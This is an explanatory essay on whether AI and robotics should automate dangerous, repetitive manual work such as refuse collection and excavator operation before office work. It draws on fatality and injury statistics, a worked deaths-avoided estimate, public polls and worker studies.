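# Putting dangerous and repetitive physical work before office work in AI development

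## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

The proposal is that artificial intelligence (AI) should take over dangerous and repetitive physical work first. Its supporters want engineers and investors to turn to jobs that injure people or wear them out, such as collecting garbage and moving earth. Office work, meaning paid work that people do mainly with information at a desk or screen, would come later, if at all. The three main alternatives are that workers should judge their own jobs, that costs should set the order, and that AI should support workers in every job.

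So far, AI development has put office work first. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Machines for physical work were less advanced. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) listed scarce real-world training data, unreliable sensors and hardware that breaks down among the problems robots still faced.

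### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the proposal is that companies, governments and researchers should spend more than they do now on machines for dangerous and tedious manual work, but nobody has to stop doing anything else. The strong form adds that society should hold back the automation of office work until machines have taken over the dangerous work.

To defend the weak form, a supporter has to show that machines can do the tasks, that using them reduces injuries rather than shifting them to mechanics or passers-by, and that the money is well spent. The case for a driverless truck is poor if a cheap rear-view camera prevents as many deaths.

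The strong form needs all of that, plus evidence that delaying office software would speed up the automation of dangerous physical work. If programmers who stop building office software do not go on to build refuse trucks, the delay gives up the benefits of that software without making refuse collectors safer. A supporter could answer that the delay protects office workers, but that is a different reason and needs evidence about lost jobs and wages, not injuries. A high death rate among refuse collectors therefore supports the weak form but adds little support for the strong one.

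### "Dull, dirty and dangerous"

Roboticists often describe the work they think machines should take over as "dull, dirty and dangerous". Riek and Irani trace the phrase to Japan's "3K" jobs, which were *kitanai* (dirty), *kitsui* (demanding) and *kiken* (dangerous) and fell mostly to migrants and people of low social standing. The English phrase is not an exact translation, because "dull" refers to tedium, while *kitsui* refers to work that is hard on a person.

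For a phrase that justifies so much research, it has had little scrutiny. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, went through 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that use it. Only 25 defined any of the three words, and only 80 named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Nakajima and colleagues took their own definitions from social science:

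- Dangerous work results in injury or a risk of harm.
- Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral taint, so a debt collector's job can qualify as well as a refuse collector's.
- Dull work is repetitive and leaves the worker little autonomy.

The last definition has two parts, and a job can meet one without the other. Refuse collection may be an example. 57% of workers report making repetitive motions continually or almost continually, according to *Refuse and Recyclable Material Collectors* in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Nakajima and colleagues also describe the job as low in autonomy because only 39% of workers report freedom to set their tasks, priorities and goals. But that figure includes only workers who chose "a lot of freedom", the top answer, and not those who chose "some freedom", so it is weak support for calling the job dull.

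### Two jobs, task by task

A task is one activity, such as lifting a bin. An occupation is the set of tasks an employer pays one worker to do. Machines usually take over individual tasks rather than whole occupations, and a dangerous occupation can include many harmless tasks.

According to the task list in O*NET OnLine, refuse collectors start a shift by inspecting the truck and checking road and weather conditions. The crew then drives a set route. At each stop on a traditional route, a crew member climbs down, brings the bin to the truck, works the hoist that tips it and climbs back on. Collectors also run the compactor, tag bins that contain the wrong items, make special pickups of items such as old computers, and tell the dispatcher about delays or unsafe sites. At the end of the shift, they empty the truck at a disposal site, refuel it, clean it and write up any defects.

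The danger is concentrated around the moving truck. *Preventing Struck-by Injuries and Deaths When Working with Refuse Trucks*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), identifies two risky tasks: standing on the riding steps, and moving waste behind and around the vehicle. Reversing is also risky. Under the guidance, nobody should ride the steps while the truck backs up, and the driver should stop on losing sight of the spotter, the colleague on foot who guides the truck. NIOSH counted 310 work deaths associated with refuse trucks from 2012 to 2022. Transport incidents, which include collisions and vehicles striking workers, accounted for 74% of them.

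Climbing, lifting and tipping are the repetitive part of the job, and much of that work is also dangerous because of where it happens. Tagging bins, talking to the dispatcher and reporting defects are not especially dangerous or repetitive. Driving is harder to classify because it exposes the crew to traffic, but a driver in a cab is much better protected than a colleague on the back step.

An excavator operator runs a machine with a bucket on a long arm. In construction, the job falls under O*NET OnLine's *Operating Engineers and Other Construction Equipment Operators*, a broad group that also includes bulldozer drivers. Before digging, the operator studies the plans, checks the fuel and locates buried pipes and wires. The operator lines the machine up with stakes that mark the intended ground level, then fills the bucket, swings, empties it and swings back, hundreds of times, while watching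 for hand signals from the crew. Between these tasks, the operator makes repairs and keeps records. The tasks are similar in mines and quarries, though O*NET OnLine's *Excavating and Loading Machine and Dragline Operators, Surface Mining* adds building ramps, clearing slides and mud, and some shovelling by hand.

Digging and loading are the repetitive tasks in this job. Half of the construction operators and 46% of the mining operators report repetitive motions continually or almost continually. Half of the construction group and 71% of the mining group also experience whole-body vibration every day. The sudden dangers are striking a buried line, tipping the machine over, and hitting somebody on the ground. Reading plans and keeping records carry little risk of these accidents.

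In construction, 77% of operators work within arm's length of other people, so a machine that replaces the operator still has a crew around it. In surface mining, 28% of operators have nobody within 100 feet.

### From driver aids to driverless machines

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person did before. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person who still does the task, as a reversing camera helps a driver. An automated side loader is a refuse truck whose driver empties bins with a mechanical arm worked from the cab. It automates the lifting but not the driving. Nakajima and colleagues point out that such a truck needs only one worker. The colleague who used to lift the bins may therefore lose their job. Economists call this loss of jobs or hours displacement, and it can happen even when the machine seems like augmentation to the person operating it.

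Beyond such tools, machines differ in how much they do by themselves and in where they leave the human.

| Step | What the machine does by itself | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Driver aids | Warns of an obstacle, or brakes | In the cab |
| Remote control | Little or nothing | Away from the machine, working its controls |
| Supervised autonomy | The task | On board or beside it, ready to take over |
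| Operator-free autonomy | The task, until it gets stuck | At a distance, answering calls for help |

Riek and Irani give examples of this range. People steer underwater exploration vehicles entirely by remote control, a robot vacuum cleaner works alone until its owner takes over in a tricky corner, and airport terminal trains run fully autonomously.

More autonomy does not always make the operator safer. Remote control needs no AI but takes the operator out of a machine that might roll over, while supervised autonomy can need a lot of AI and still leave a person in the seat. For the proposal, where people are matters at least as much as how capable the machine is, and this applies to people on foot as well as operators.

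"Operator-free" systems can still depend on workers. Riek and Irani use the word "fauxtomation" for systems that look autonomous while people behind the scenes steer them or fix them when they break. For example, Nakajima and colleagues note that remote technicians step in when driverless cars struggle, and that few outsiders knew about these technicians when the cars first went into service.

### How danger is measured

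The usual measure of deadly work is the fatal injury rate, the number of deaths from work injuries in a year per 100,000 full-time workers. The method page for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* gives the official US formula:

R = (N ÷ EH) × 200,000,000

N is the number of deaths in a group, and EH is the total hours the group worked in the year. The 200 million is the number of hours that 100,000 people would work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

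Dividing by hours makes large and small occupations comparable. *Challenges in calculating occupational fatality rates* (Galantucci and Monaco, 2022) gives the example of 2019, when 51 US cashiers and 46 loggers died from work injuries. There are far more cashiers, so the risk to a logger was about 30 times higher. The rate describes a 40-hour week, so it understates the yearly risk to people who work longer weeks, as 64% of refuse collectors do.

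The count of deaths is reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counts 5,070 deaths, based on a review of more than 25,500 documents. It excludes deaths from illness unless an injury triggered the illness, so a worker who dies of lung disease after decades of breathing dust is not counted.

The figures for hours worked are less reliable, because they come from a household survey that covers only a sample of people and classifies each person by main job. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives refuse collectors 36 deaths and a rate of 37.4, which implies about 96,000 full-time workers. O*NET OnLine puts employment in the occupation at 147,900 in the same year. If they all worked full time, the rate would be about 24, roughly a third lower. Perhaps the employment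 figures differ because some collectors describe themselves to the survey as truck drivers.

A second problem is that the numbers are small. In a group of 96,000, one more death adds about one point to the rate, and even if the underlying risk stayed the same, chance would move a count of 36 by about six in a typical year. The published rate for refuse collectors has swung by more than that. Resource Recycling's *Data Corner* (2023) reported 33.1 for 2020 and 27.9 for 2021. The rate then nearly doubled, from 22.6 in 2022 to 41.4 in 2023, which moved the job from seventh deadliest in the country to fourth. The two main US waste industry associations, NWRA and SWANA (2025), responded with serious concerns about the margin of error. They have an interest in a lower ranking, but figures for solid waste collection, a related category, give them some support. Deaths there rose much less, from 31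 in 2022 to 35 in 2023, and then fell to 32 in 2024, according to Waste Dive, a trade publication.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids naming a "most dangerous" job. It publishes a national rate only for groups with at least five deaths and 40 million hours of work, and its *Dangerous jobs* page explains why, using elephant trainers as an example. There are so few of them that one or two deaths would put them at the top of the table for that year, but in most years none die and they would be at the bottom. An average over several years is a better guide for any small occupation.

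Non-fatal injuries are much more common, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics expresses them per 100 full-time workers. Its *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 2.3 for private industry as a whole, 0.3 for finance and insurance, and 4.4 for transport and warehousing. Broad categories can hide the risk of a particular job. Waste management is grouped with administrative and support services, and their combined rate of 1.7 is below average, but Nakajima and colleagues put the rate for refuse collectors at 3.6 times the national average.

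These figures depend on employers' records, which miss many cases. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) describes a Washington State study that compared the bureau's injury survey with workers' compensation claims from 2002 to 2011. The survey included only about 70% of the claims it should have. Large private construction firms were among the worst at reporting, and state and local governments were among the best. This matters here because many excavator operators work for construction firms and many refuse collectors work for local government. The survey missed sprains and strains more often than fractures. Since lifting bins all day tends to cause strains, the records probably understate wear on the body more than they understate accidents.

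Much of the gap seems to come from mistakes. When researchers asked Washington employers about 171 missing claims, they traced 45% to faulty injury logs, caused by misread rules or clerical errors, and another 15% to mistakes in filling in the survey. But some injuries never reach an employer's log or a compensation office. Nakajima and colleagues cite research on workers who fear telling a supervisor, cannot afford time off, or do not connect a health problem with the job.

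Nobody knows the size of the undercount. Private employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025. The AFL-CIO, a US union federation, estimates the true number at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year, a range quoted in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Dividing the official count by Washington's 70% would give only about 3.4 million, though that study could not include injuries for which nobody filed a claim.

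## The case for putting dangerous and tedious manual work first

The argument has four premises:

- Manual jobs such as refuse collection kill and disable people far more often than office jobs do.
- The harm falls mainly on people who have few other ways to earn a living.
- A machine can take over the danger, and a wrecked machine matters far less than a dead or injured person.
- Office work gives people more of what they value in working.

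Whether the jobs are dangerous and whom they hurt are questions of fact. The premise about machines combines a value judgment, that people matter more than equipment, with a factual claim, that removing the worker removes the danger. The premise about office work also combines fact and value, because surveys can show what people value but not what society should protect.

Unlike the weak form of the proposal, the strong form needs the premise about office work, or some other reason to keep machines out of offices for now.

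### How dangerous the jobs are

US refuse collectors die from work injuries at about 60 times the rate of office support staff. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and are for 2024, except the office figures, which are for 2022 and come from the bureau's *Number and rate of fatal work injuries, civilian workers*.

| Occupation | Deaths in the year | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
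|---|---|---|
| Refuse and recyclable material collectors | 36 | 37.4 |
| Construction laborers | 334 | 15.8 |
| Construction equipment operators | 49 | 11.7 |
| All workers | 5,070 | 3.3 |
| Construction managers | 15 | 1.2 |
| Office and administrative support (2022) | 82 | 0.6 |

Deaths among office support staff rose to 91 in 2024, which would put their death rate at about 0.7 if their hours stayed the same. Errors in the statistics cannot explain a gap this wide between office staff and refuse collectors. Even in 2022, when the refuse collectors' rate fell to 22.6, it was almost 40 times the office rate.

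Refuse collectors' rates averaged about 32 from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, someone who collected refuse full time for 40 years would have about a 1 in 80 chance of dying from a work injury. For someone in office support, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

But other jobs have a stronger claim than refuse collection to go first. Loggers died at a rate of 110.4 and roofers at 48.7. The bureau groups truck drivers with delivery drivers who also sell goods. This group had a lower rate, 25.7, but 950 of them died, 26 times as many as refuse collectors. Refuse collection ranks high by individual risk but low by number of deaths. Choosing between loggers and truck drivers requires a value judgment about whether to help the workers at greatest risk or prevent the most deaths.

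The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that 3.95 million US work injuries needed medical attention in 2024, about 900 for every preventable death. According to Waste Dive, employers recorded 5.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at recycling sorting plants that year, compared with 2.3 across private industry.

Work-related disease may do more harm than workplace accidents. In Great Britain, past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes an estimated 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, according to *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) by the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. Accidents killed 126 workers in the year to March 2026. Many of the disease deaths result from asbestos that people breathed in decades ago, so today's machines could not have prevented them.

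In Britain, waste and recycling had 5.47 deaths per 100,000 workers, against 0.37 for all industries (Health and Safety Executive, 2026). Circular's *Waste and recycling still among most dangerous sectors to work in* reports that this rate is based on only six deaths. Over five years, the waste rate was about 10 times the average and the construction rate about 5 times. The US ratios for 2024 were similar, at 11 times the average for refuse collectors and 5 times for construction laborers.

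The two countries' rates are not comparable because the British figures leave out crashes on public roads and cover whole industries, including office staff.

The British record also raises a difficulty for the proposal, because most of the fall in workplace deaths came before modern AI existed. Accidents at work killed 495 people in 1981 and 217 in 2005/06, and the yearly number is now three quarters lower than in 1981. Some of that fall probably came from people leaving heavy industry, and some from ordinary safety measures. AI therefore has to do better than measures as cheap as a rear-view camera.

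### Who gets hurt

In 2024, Hispanic or Latino workers had the highest work-related death rate of any ethnic group in the United States for the eighth year in a row, at 4.3 per 100,000, according to the National Safety Council's *Work Injuries and Illnesses by Race or Ethnic Origin*. Of the 1,229 who died, 842 were born abroad, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. In Britain, self-employed workers die at about three times the rate of employees, partly because more of them work in dangerous industries. People aged 60 and over made up 12% of the British workforce in 2025/26 but about a third of the work-related deaths.

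These figures only partly support the premise. The Hispanic rate is 30% above the US average, while the refuse collectors' rate is 11 times the average, so occupation matters much more than ethnicity. The figures also cannot show whether the people who died had other choices. A recent migrant without local qualifications may well have had few, but an experienced self-employed builder may have had many.

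Losing a job is also worse for people with few alternatives. If a collector cannot easily find other work, a machine that removes the danger may remove the collector's income as well. Having few alternatives is therefore a stronger reason to make the job safer than to replace the person who does it.

### Handing the danger to a machine

Few people would dispute that a collector's death is a worse loss than a crushed truck, which money can replace. But that settles the case for automating waste collection first only if removing the crew also removes the danger, and some of the danger remains. In Britain, waste and recycling accidents killed six workers and three members of the public in 2025/26. A truck without a crew protects passers-by only if it detects and avoids them better than a driver would.

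A simple calculation gives the number of deaths that a machine could prevent in a year:

Deaths avoided = W × R × S × E × A

W is the number of workers and R is their fatal injury rate. S is the share of deaths caused by the tasks the machine removes. E is effectiveness, the fraction of those deaths the machine prevents after subtracting any new deaths it causes. A is adoption, the fraction of the work that such machines do.

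One hypothetical example is a refuse truck that drives and loads with no crew. The official 2024 rate of 37.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers implies about 96,000 such workers, so W × R is 96,000 × 37.4 ÷ 100,000, or about 36 deaths.

For S, Waste Dive reports that 23 of the 32 deaths in solid waste collection in 2024 were transportation incidents, or 72%. Nobody has measured E or A for a truck like this, so suppose that it prevents 75% of those deaths and serves 20% of routes:

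36 × 0.72 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 3.9 deaths avoided a year

The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Factor | Low and high values | Deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before automation (W × R) | 22 to 40 | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Share from tasks removed (S) | 48% to 95% | 2.6 to 5.1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | 40% to 95% | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Adoption (A) | 2% to 80% | 0.4 to 15.6 |

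The range for deaths comes from applying the lowest and highest death rates since 2020 to the same 96,000 workers. The low value for S is the share of worker deaths in the British waste industry in which a moving vehicle struck the worker. The high value is based on the assumption that a truck without a crew would also prevent most falls and crushing injuries. The ranges for effectiveness and adoption are guesses.

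Adoption matters most in practice. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but adoption could be almost nothing or almost everything, while the other factors vary by about a factor of two. An excellent truck would save almost nobody if few cities could afford it. A cheap driver aid that prevented only 20% of the transportation deaths would avoid about five deaths a year if every truck had one, more than the crewless truck would on a fifth of the routes.

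The estimate for the crewless truck may still be too high, because operators would probably use the truck first on wide, quiet streets, where it works best and crews face less danger than on busy roads. Choosing S also requires care in other occupations, because the official count includes deaths that have little to do with any task. Of the 5,070 US deaths in that count for 2024, 410 were drug or alcohol overdoses and 263 were suicides.

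Even a perfect truck on every route would prevent only about 26 transportation deaths a year, or 0.5% of all US work deaths. If the same values of S, E and A held for truck drivers, about 100 deaths would be avoided instead of four. The risk to each collector and the non-fatal injuries, which the calculation leaves out, are therefore better arguments for starting with refuse collection than the number of lives saved. For example, a machine that only lifted bins might prevent many strains even if it prevented few deaths.

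### Laundry, art and the value of office work

Many people met this idea through a social media post by the author Joanna Maciejewska. On 29 March 2024 she wrote that AI was going in the wrong direction, and that she wanted it to take over her "laundry and dishes" and leave her free to make art and write, instead of the reverse. Hidde de Vries, a web accessibility specialist, reproduced the post on a blog. The original post had nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*, and people were still sharing it in late 2025.

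Maciejewska's remark memorably expressed the complaint that machines were taking the rewarding work and leaving people the drudgery. It is closer to the strong form of the proposal than to the weak one, because she objected to what AI was doing as well as to what it wasn't doing. But laundry is unpaid and rarely dangerous, and most office work is not art. To use the remark to argue for automating refuse collection first, a supporter would have to add the evidence about injuries and show that accounting work deserves the same protection as writing novels.

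The technology writer Alberto Romero (2025) gave a serious reply in *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores*. He accepted that dishwashers and washing machines did not meet Maciejewska's request, because she wanted a machine to do the whole job, including the carrying and unloading. He objected that chores are "the most common manifestation of your agency", one of the ordinary ways people run their own lives. He also thought it a mistake to judge a technology mainly by what it fails to do.

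The point about agency holds for housework, because people decide when and how to wash their own dishes. It is weaker for a collector who empties hundreds of other people's bins along a set route. Still, Romero is right that physical work is not a burden simply because it is physical, and the fourth premise tends to assume that it is.

The public also supports automating a mix of manual and office jobs. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports support for automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and 58% with an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The jobs people were willing to hand over included clerks and data entry keyers, as well as cashiers and conveyor operators,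 whose work AI could not yet fully do.

Friis and Riley also measured moral objection to AI taking over each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*. Search marketing strategists, who work at a screen, scored 2.31, and file clerks scored lowest of the ten occupations in Harvard's chart. HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that about 12% of occupations drew strong objections, including athletes, artists and funeral directors.

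This is evidence against the strong form. People want to keep machines out of care, worship, art and sport, some of which involve physical work, but they show little wish to protect office work in general. The results fit a narrower version of Maciejewska's complaint, because respondents wanted to protect artists, among others. The answers about conveyor operators give the weak form some support, although Friis and Riley did not ask which jobs AI should take over first.

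### What other polls found

Polls have found broad approval for giving dangerous work to machines since before the current wave of AI. In late 2014, Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, surveyed 27,801 people, and 85% agreed that robots were necessary for dangerous or difficult jobs, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. This result supports only the weak form of the argument, since a person can agree with that statement and still welcome machines in offices.

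The best-known US result comes closer to the strong form. In a 2017 survey, *Automation in Everyday Life*, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine that machines could do most human jobs. In that scenario, 85% supported limiting machines mostly to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people, and only 3% strongly opposed it. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. Such a limit would go further than the strong form because it would keep machines out of most office work permanently rather than temporarily.

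But the question did not mention any drawbacks of the limit. Pew also asked people to choose between limiting how many jobs businesses can automate and saying that businesses are justified in replacing people if they get better work at lower cost. Limits drew 58% support overall, 70% among people with no more than a high school diploma, and 41% among those with four-year degrees. The survey is also old. Its respondents thought that, of seven occupations, fast food workers were the most likely to lose their jobs to machines, and they were evenly split on software engineers.

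In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 66% of Europeans surveyed in April and May 2024 agreed that AI is necessary because it can do jobs that people see as boring or repetitive. Agreement was 73% to 74% among managers and other white-collar workers but 51% among people who had left education by the age of 15. This gives the weak form partial support at best, because boring jobs include plenty of office work, and the people with the least schooling, who are more likely to do manual jobs, were less likely to agree.

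*Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports on a 2026 US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov. Most people would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% would be comfortable with them at a self-checkout. Stock rooms and loading docks involve plenty of lifting, so the answers give some support to the weak form. But robots there are also less visible to customers, and people may prefer robots that they do not have to meet. The reported answers have no bearing on whether office work should wait.

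Other polls suggest that people see manual work as worth keeping. For *Industry Jobs* (2025), YouGov asked 1,100 US adults whether the country would be better off if more Americans worked in various industries. Yes answers came from 56% for construction and 60% for manufacturing, compared with 32% for finance and 21% for real estate. The question was about the good of the country, not the satisfaction of the workers, and it did not mention machines. Still, the lower support for finance and real estate than for construction makes it harder to defend the strong form by appealing to public opinion.

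In April 2026, nearly 1,000 US voters explained in their own words how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Some recommended the skilled trades, according to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026). The proposal would automate some of the work those voters were relying on early, although a plumber's job is very different from a refuse collector's.

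In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. That result does not show which jobs they would rather see go first, so general worry about jobs doesn't bear on either form of the case.

People also worry less about their own jobs than about other people's. Respondents to the robot survey expected machines to take jobs within five years, but not theirs. *What is Work For?* (2026) found a similar pattern among British and American workers, who thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, though workers in Denmark and India thought the opposite. Friis and Riley did not ask respondents about automating their own occupations, and Riley told HBS Working Knowledge that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

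## The objection that workers should judge their own jobs

Most of these polls asked the public about jobs that other people do. Some critics of the proposal object that the people who do a job know best what is wrong with it and whether a machine should take it over. These critics accept that some work is too dangerous for people, but they suspect that many unpopular jobs would be good ones with better pay, a gentler pace and more power for the workers.

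### "No one wants those jobs anyway"

Riek and Irani, a roboticist and a social scientist at the University of California San Diego, call this common argument for robots a myth. They argue that many jobs are dirty or dull only because of how employers and society treat the people who do them. Few workers who fear dismissal or deportation will complain, so employers can leave conditions as they are. Looking after an elderly person can be safe and caring work if the carer has proper equipment, enough time and fair pay. A dull job can become more interesting if workers set their own pace or alternate it with other tasks.

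If that is right, a shortage of willing workers is not enough reason to automate a job, because better conditions might solve the problem and leave people with an income. Riek and Irani also point to research finding that oil rig workers, sanitation workers and gravediggers usually see themselves positively despite the stigma. They conclude that workers are "in the best position to judge their jobs", including whether those jobs should continue to exist.

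Riek and Irani make an exception for highly toxic and dangerous work, such as cleaning up hazardous waste or clearing mines from war zones, which they agree is well suited to robots. But someone has to decide how dangerous a job must be to qualify. Refuse collection is a hard case because US refuse collectors die on the job at 11 times the average rate, yet Riek and Irani use sanitation workers as an example of people who can value a stigmatized job.

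Riek and Irani describe their article as, in a sense, "a motivated literature review". They collected research to rebut common arguments for automation rather than to weigh both sides. Their examples show that poor conditions can make a job bad, but they don't show how many bad jobs better conditions would fix.

### Questions to ask before automating a job

Nakajima and colleagues also think that workers' views are central, and they have no obvious reason to be hostile to robots, since they work at a robotics research institute in Massachusetts. Their review suggests that roboticists rarely look closely at the jobs they hope to automate. Few of the 919 papers it covered defined "dull, dirty and dangerous" or named a job.

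The researchers searched two engineering libraries and a broader research index for peer-reviewed work in English, excluding books. A program then extracted every sentence containing the key terms, along with the three sentences before and after it. One researcher read these passages and noted any jobs, tasks and definitions. This method could miss a job discussed several paragraphs away from the key terms, so the count of papers that named one may be somewhat low.

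Only 21% of the papers cited a source for the phrase, and those sources were most often about drones. Many of the definitions came from military flying, where "dull" meant a patrol too long for a pilot to endure. These definitions don't help much in deciding whether a robot should empty bins.

As a remedy, Nakajima and colleagues propose a worksheet with four questions:

- What information is there about injuries and harmful exposures in this job?
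- What information is there about its physical, social or moral taint?
- What information is there about routine and autonomy?
- How do the workers themselves make sense of the job, for better and for worse?

The last question applies to each of the other three. Someone filling in the worksheet would use both injury records and interviews, and consider how each might be biased. The worksheet has no overall score and no rule for resolving conflicting answers. Nakajima and colleagues use refuse collection as their example, and the answers do conflict there. They found the work dangerous, dirty and partly dull, but also found that workers valued the variety and the company. A truck with a mechanical arm may spare a collector's back but leave the driver alone in the cab all day.

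### Pride, stigma and routine in refuse work

The public has a low opinion of refuse collection. On a 0-to-100 prestige scale based on a long-running US survey, refuse collectors score about 34, above embalmers at 25 but below personal care aides at 47. But prestige scores measure what other people think of a job, and a low score is not evidence that the work is boring or harmful.

Refuse collection is repetitive, but the figures do not show pure drudgery, because collectors seem to have about as much control over their work as construction equipment operators. Among collectors, 39% report a lot of freedom to set their tasks. Among equipment operators, 47% report some freedom and 17% limited freedom, according to O*NET OnLine, so at most 36% can have reported a lot.

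The best-known study of the job is by Robin Nagle, an anthropologist at New York University. Columbia Magazine's *The Pickup Artists* recounts how she went out with crews from New York City's Department of Sanitation, then passed the entrance test and worked there for a few months. She found that long-time partners hardly needed to speak because they knew each other's rhythm, that operating a mechanical street sweeper took skill, and that passers-by stopped noticing her once she put on the uniform.

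Nagle had expected the stigma to weigh heavily on the workers. She told Gabriel Thompson in *Among the Strongest* (2013) that it did for some, and that a few had kept the job secret from their neighbours for 30 years. More often, they thought they had a good job and cared more about their colleagues' opinion than the public's.

Hamilton, Redman and McMurray (2017) found similar pride in England. For *‘Lower than a Snake’s Belly’*, they interviewed 51 refuse collectors and street cleaners, about 85% of the people doing that work for one local authority. The workers saw their jobs as a valuable public service and took pride in looking after residents. The refuse collectors also had an informal arrangement that let them go home once they finished their round. This gave them some control over their time, but may also have encouraged them to hurry around traffic.

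The strongest support for Riek and Irani's claim about conditions comes from San Francisco, where refuse collectors owned the Sunset Scavenger Company as a cooperative from 1920. Hamilton and colleagues report that Stewart Perry, who studied the company from the 1960s, argued that ownership brought better pay, more secure jobs and a sense of honour. Perry and Russell write that when the men were asked what was good about the job, they did not necessarily mention pay first. Some followed life along their routes as other people follow a soap opera. A holding company later replaced the cooperative, and the Kirkus review of *The San Francisco Scavengers* describes a growing risk of conflict between the cooperative's members and the helpers they employed.

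Workers' complaints are as much a part of how they judge their jobs as their pride is. *Beyond the Symbolic*, a study of refuse collectors and street cleaners in and around London, draws on 21 interviews and on its researchers' own work on the trucks. It warns that too much attention to pride can create "false optimism" about such work. Crews collected from about 1,600 houses a day in dust they could taste, and nearly everyone complained of extreme tiredness. Managers had introduced wheeled bins on some rounds to protect workers' backs, but workers moving up to 700 bins a day said the bins hurt their wrists instead.

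### Which tasks workers want to hand over

If workers should decide which tasks machines do, the obvious step is to ask them. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Participants first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

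The average rating was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Most averages were moderate, with only 7% of tasks at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. The most common reason for a rating of 3 or higher was to free up time for more valuable work, which appeared in 69% of those responses. Repetitiveness appeared in 47%. Workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had an average above 3.

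But the survey covered only tasks that people can do on a computer, and its definition of AI agents excluded robots. Its results cannot show whether manual workers want machines to take over physical tasks such as lifting bins or digging.

If workers should judge their own jobs, that principle applies to office workers too. Many of them want software to take over part of their work, and the strong form of the proposal, which would hold back all office automation, would overrule them. Letting workers decide would protect illustrators who want to keep drawing and still allow accountants to hand over data entry.

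*Why Automate This?* (2025) comes closer to physical work. It compared the everyday activities that people want robots to do with US data on how long people spend on such activities and how they feel while doing them. Happiness and pain predicted the wish for a robot better than time did, which gives some support to starting with work that hurts. But handing over a paid job, unlike an everyday activity, can mean losing the wage. The study also found no significant link between feelings and the wish for a robot among people on low incomes, the group most relevant to refuse collection.

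A survey of manual workers would need to separate boredom from pointlessness. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) asked workers whether a task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. Refuse collectors might well call their work repetitive but could hardly call it unimportant. Nagle told Thompson that New York could be paralysed within three days if the trucks had nowhere to empty their loads.

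### Bargaining over machines

Surveys record what individual workers want, but workers can also negotiate as a group. Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* reporter, once expected technology to remove dangerous, dirty and boring work. Her book *We Are Not Machines* explains why she changed her mind, and Frances Flanagan's review, *What are we building?* (2026), describes several cases from the book.

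The most relevant case is an underground mine in Sweden, where workers agreed to self-driving trucks and loaders. They had worried that managers would use digital safety monitoring to discipline them or speed up the work, and the two sides settled this in negotiations. Swedish unions were in a strong position, with about 70% membership, and displaced workers could count on a safety net worth 80% of their previous earnings. One miner said of the truck, "We send him away, then we send him back." An Amazon warehouse worker described the opposite relationship, in which "the robot is moving and you have to move with the robot."

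The mine shows that dangerous work can be automated even when workers have a say. But it is one case that a journalist chose, so it cannot show how often such agreements succeed.

Many refuse collectors have much less bargaining power than the Swedish miners. According to The Nation's *Zero Waste Remains a Dirty Business*, when a US city lets several waste companies compete for customers, work can go to firms that bid low at the expense of safety. Workers' views can also be difficult to get. The University of Sussex's *In defence of recognition* describes how a researcher who spent three months working alongside London refuse collectors found them reluctant to talk, partly because they did not expect anyone to listen.

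### Pride and the death rate

Pride in a job does not make it safer. Nagle documented the danger as well as the comradeship, and Columbia Magazine reports that US sanitation workers die on the job at a higher rate per hour worked than police officers or firefighters. Interviews with current workers also miss some of the harm, because collectors with severe back injuries have probably left the job.

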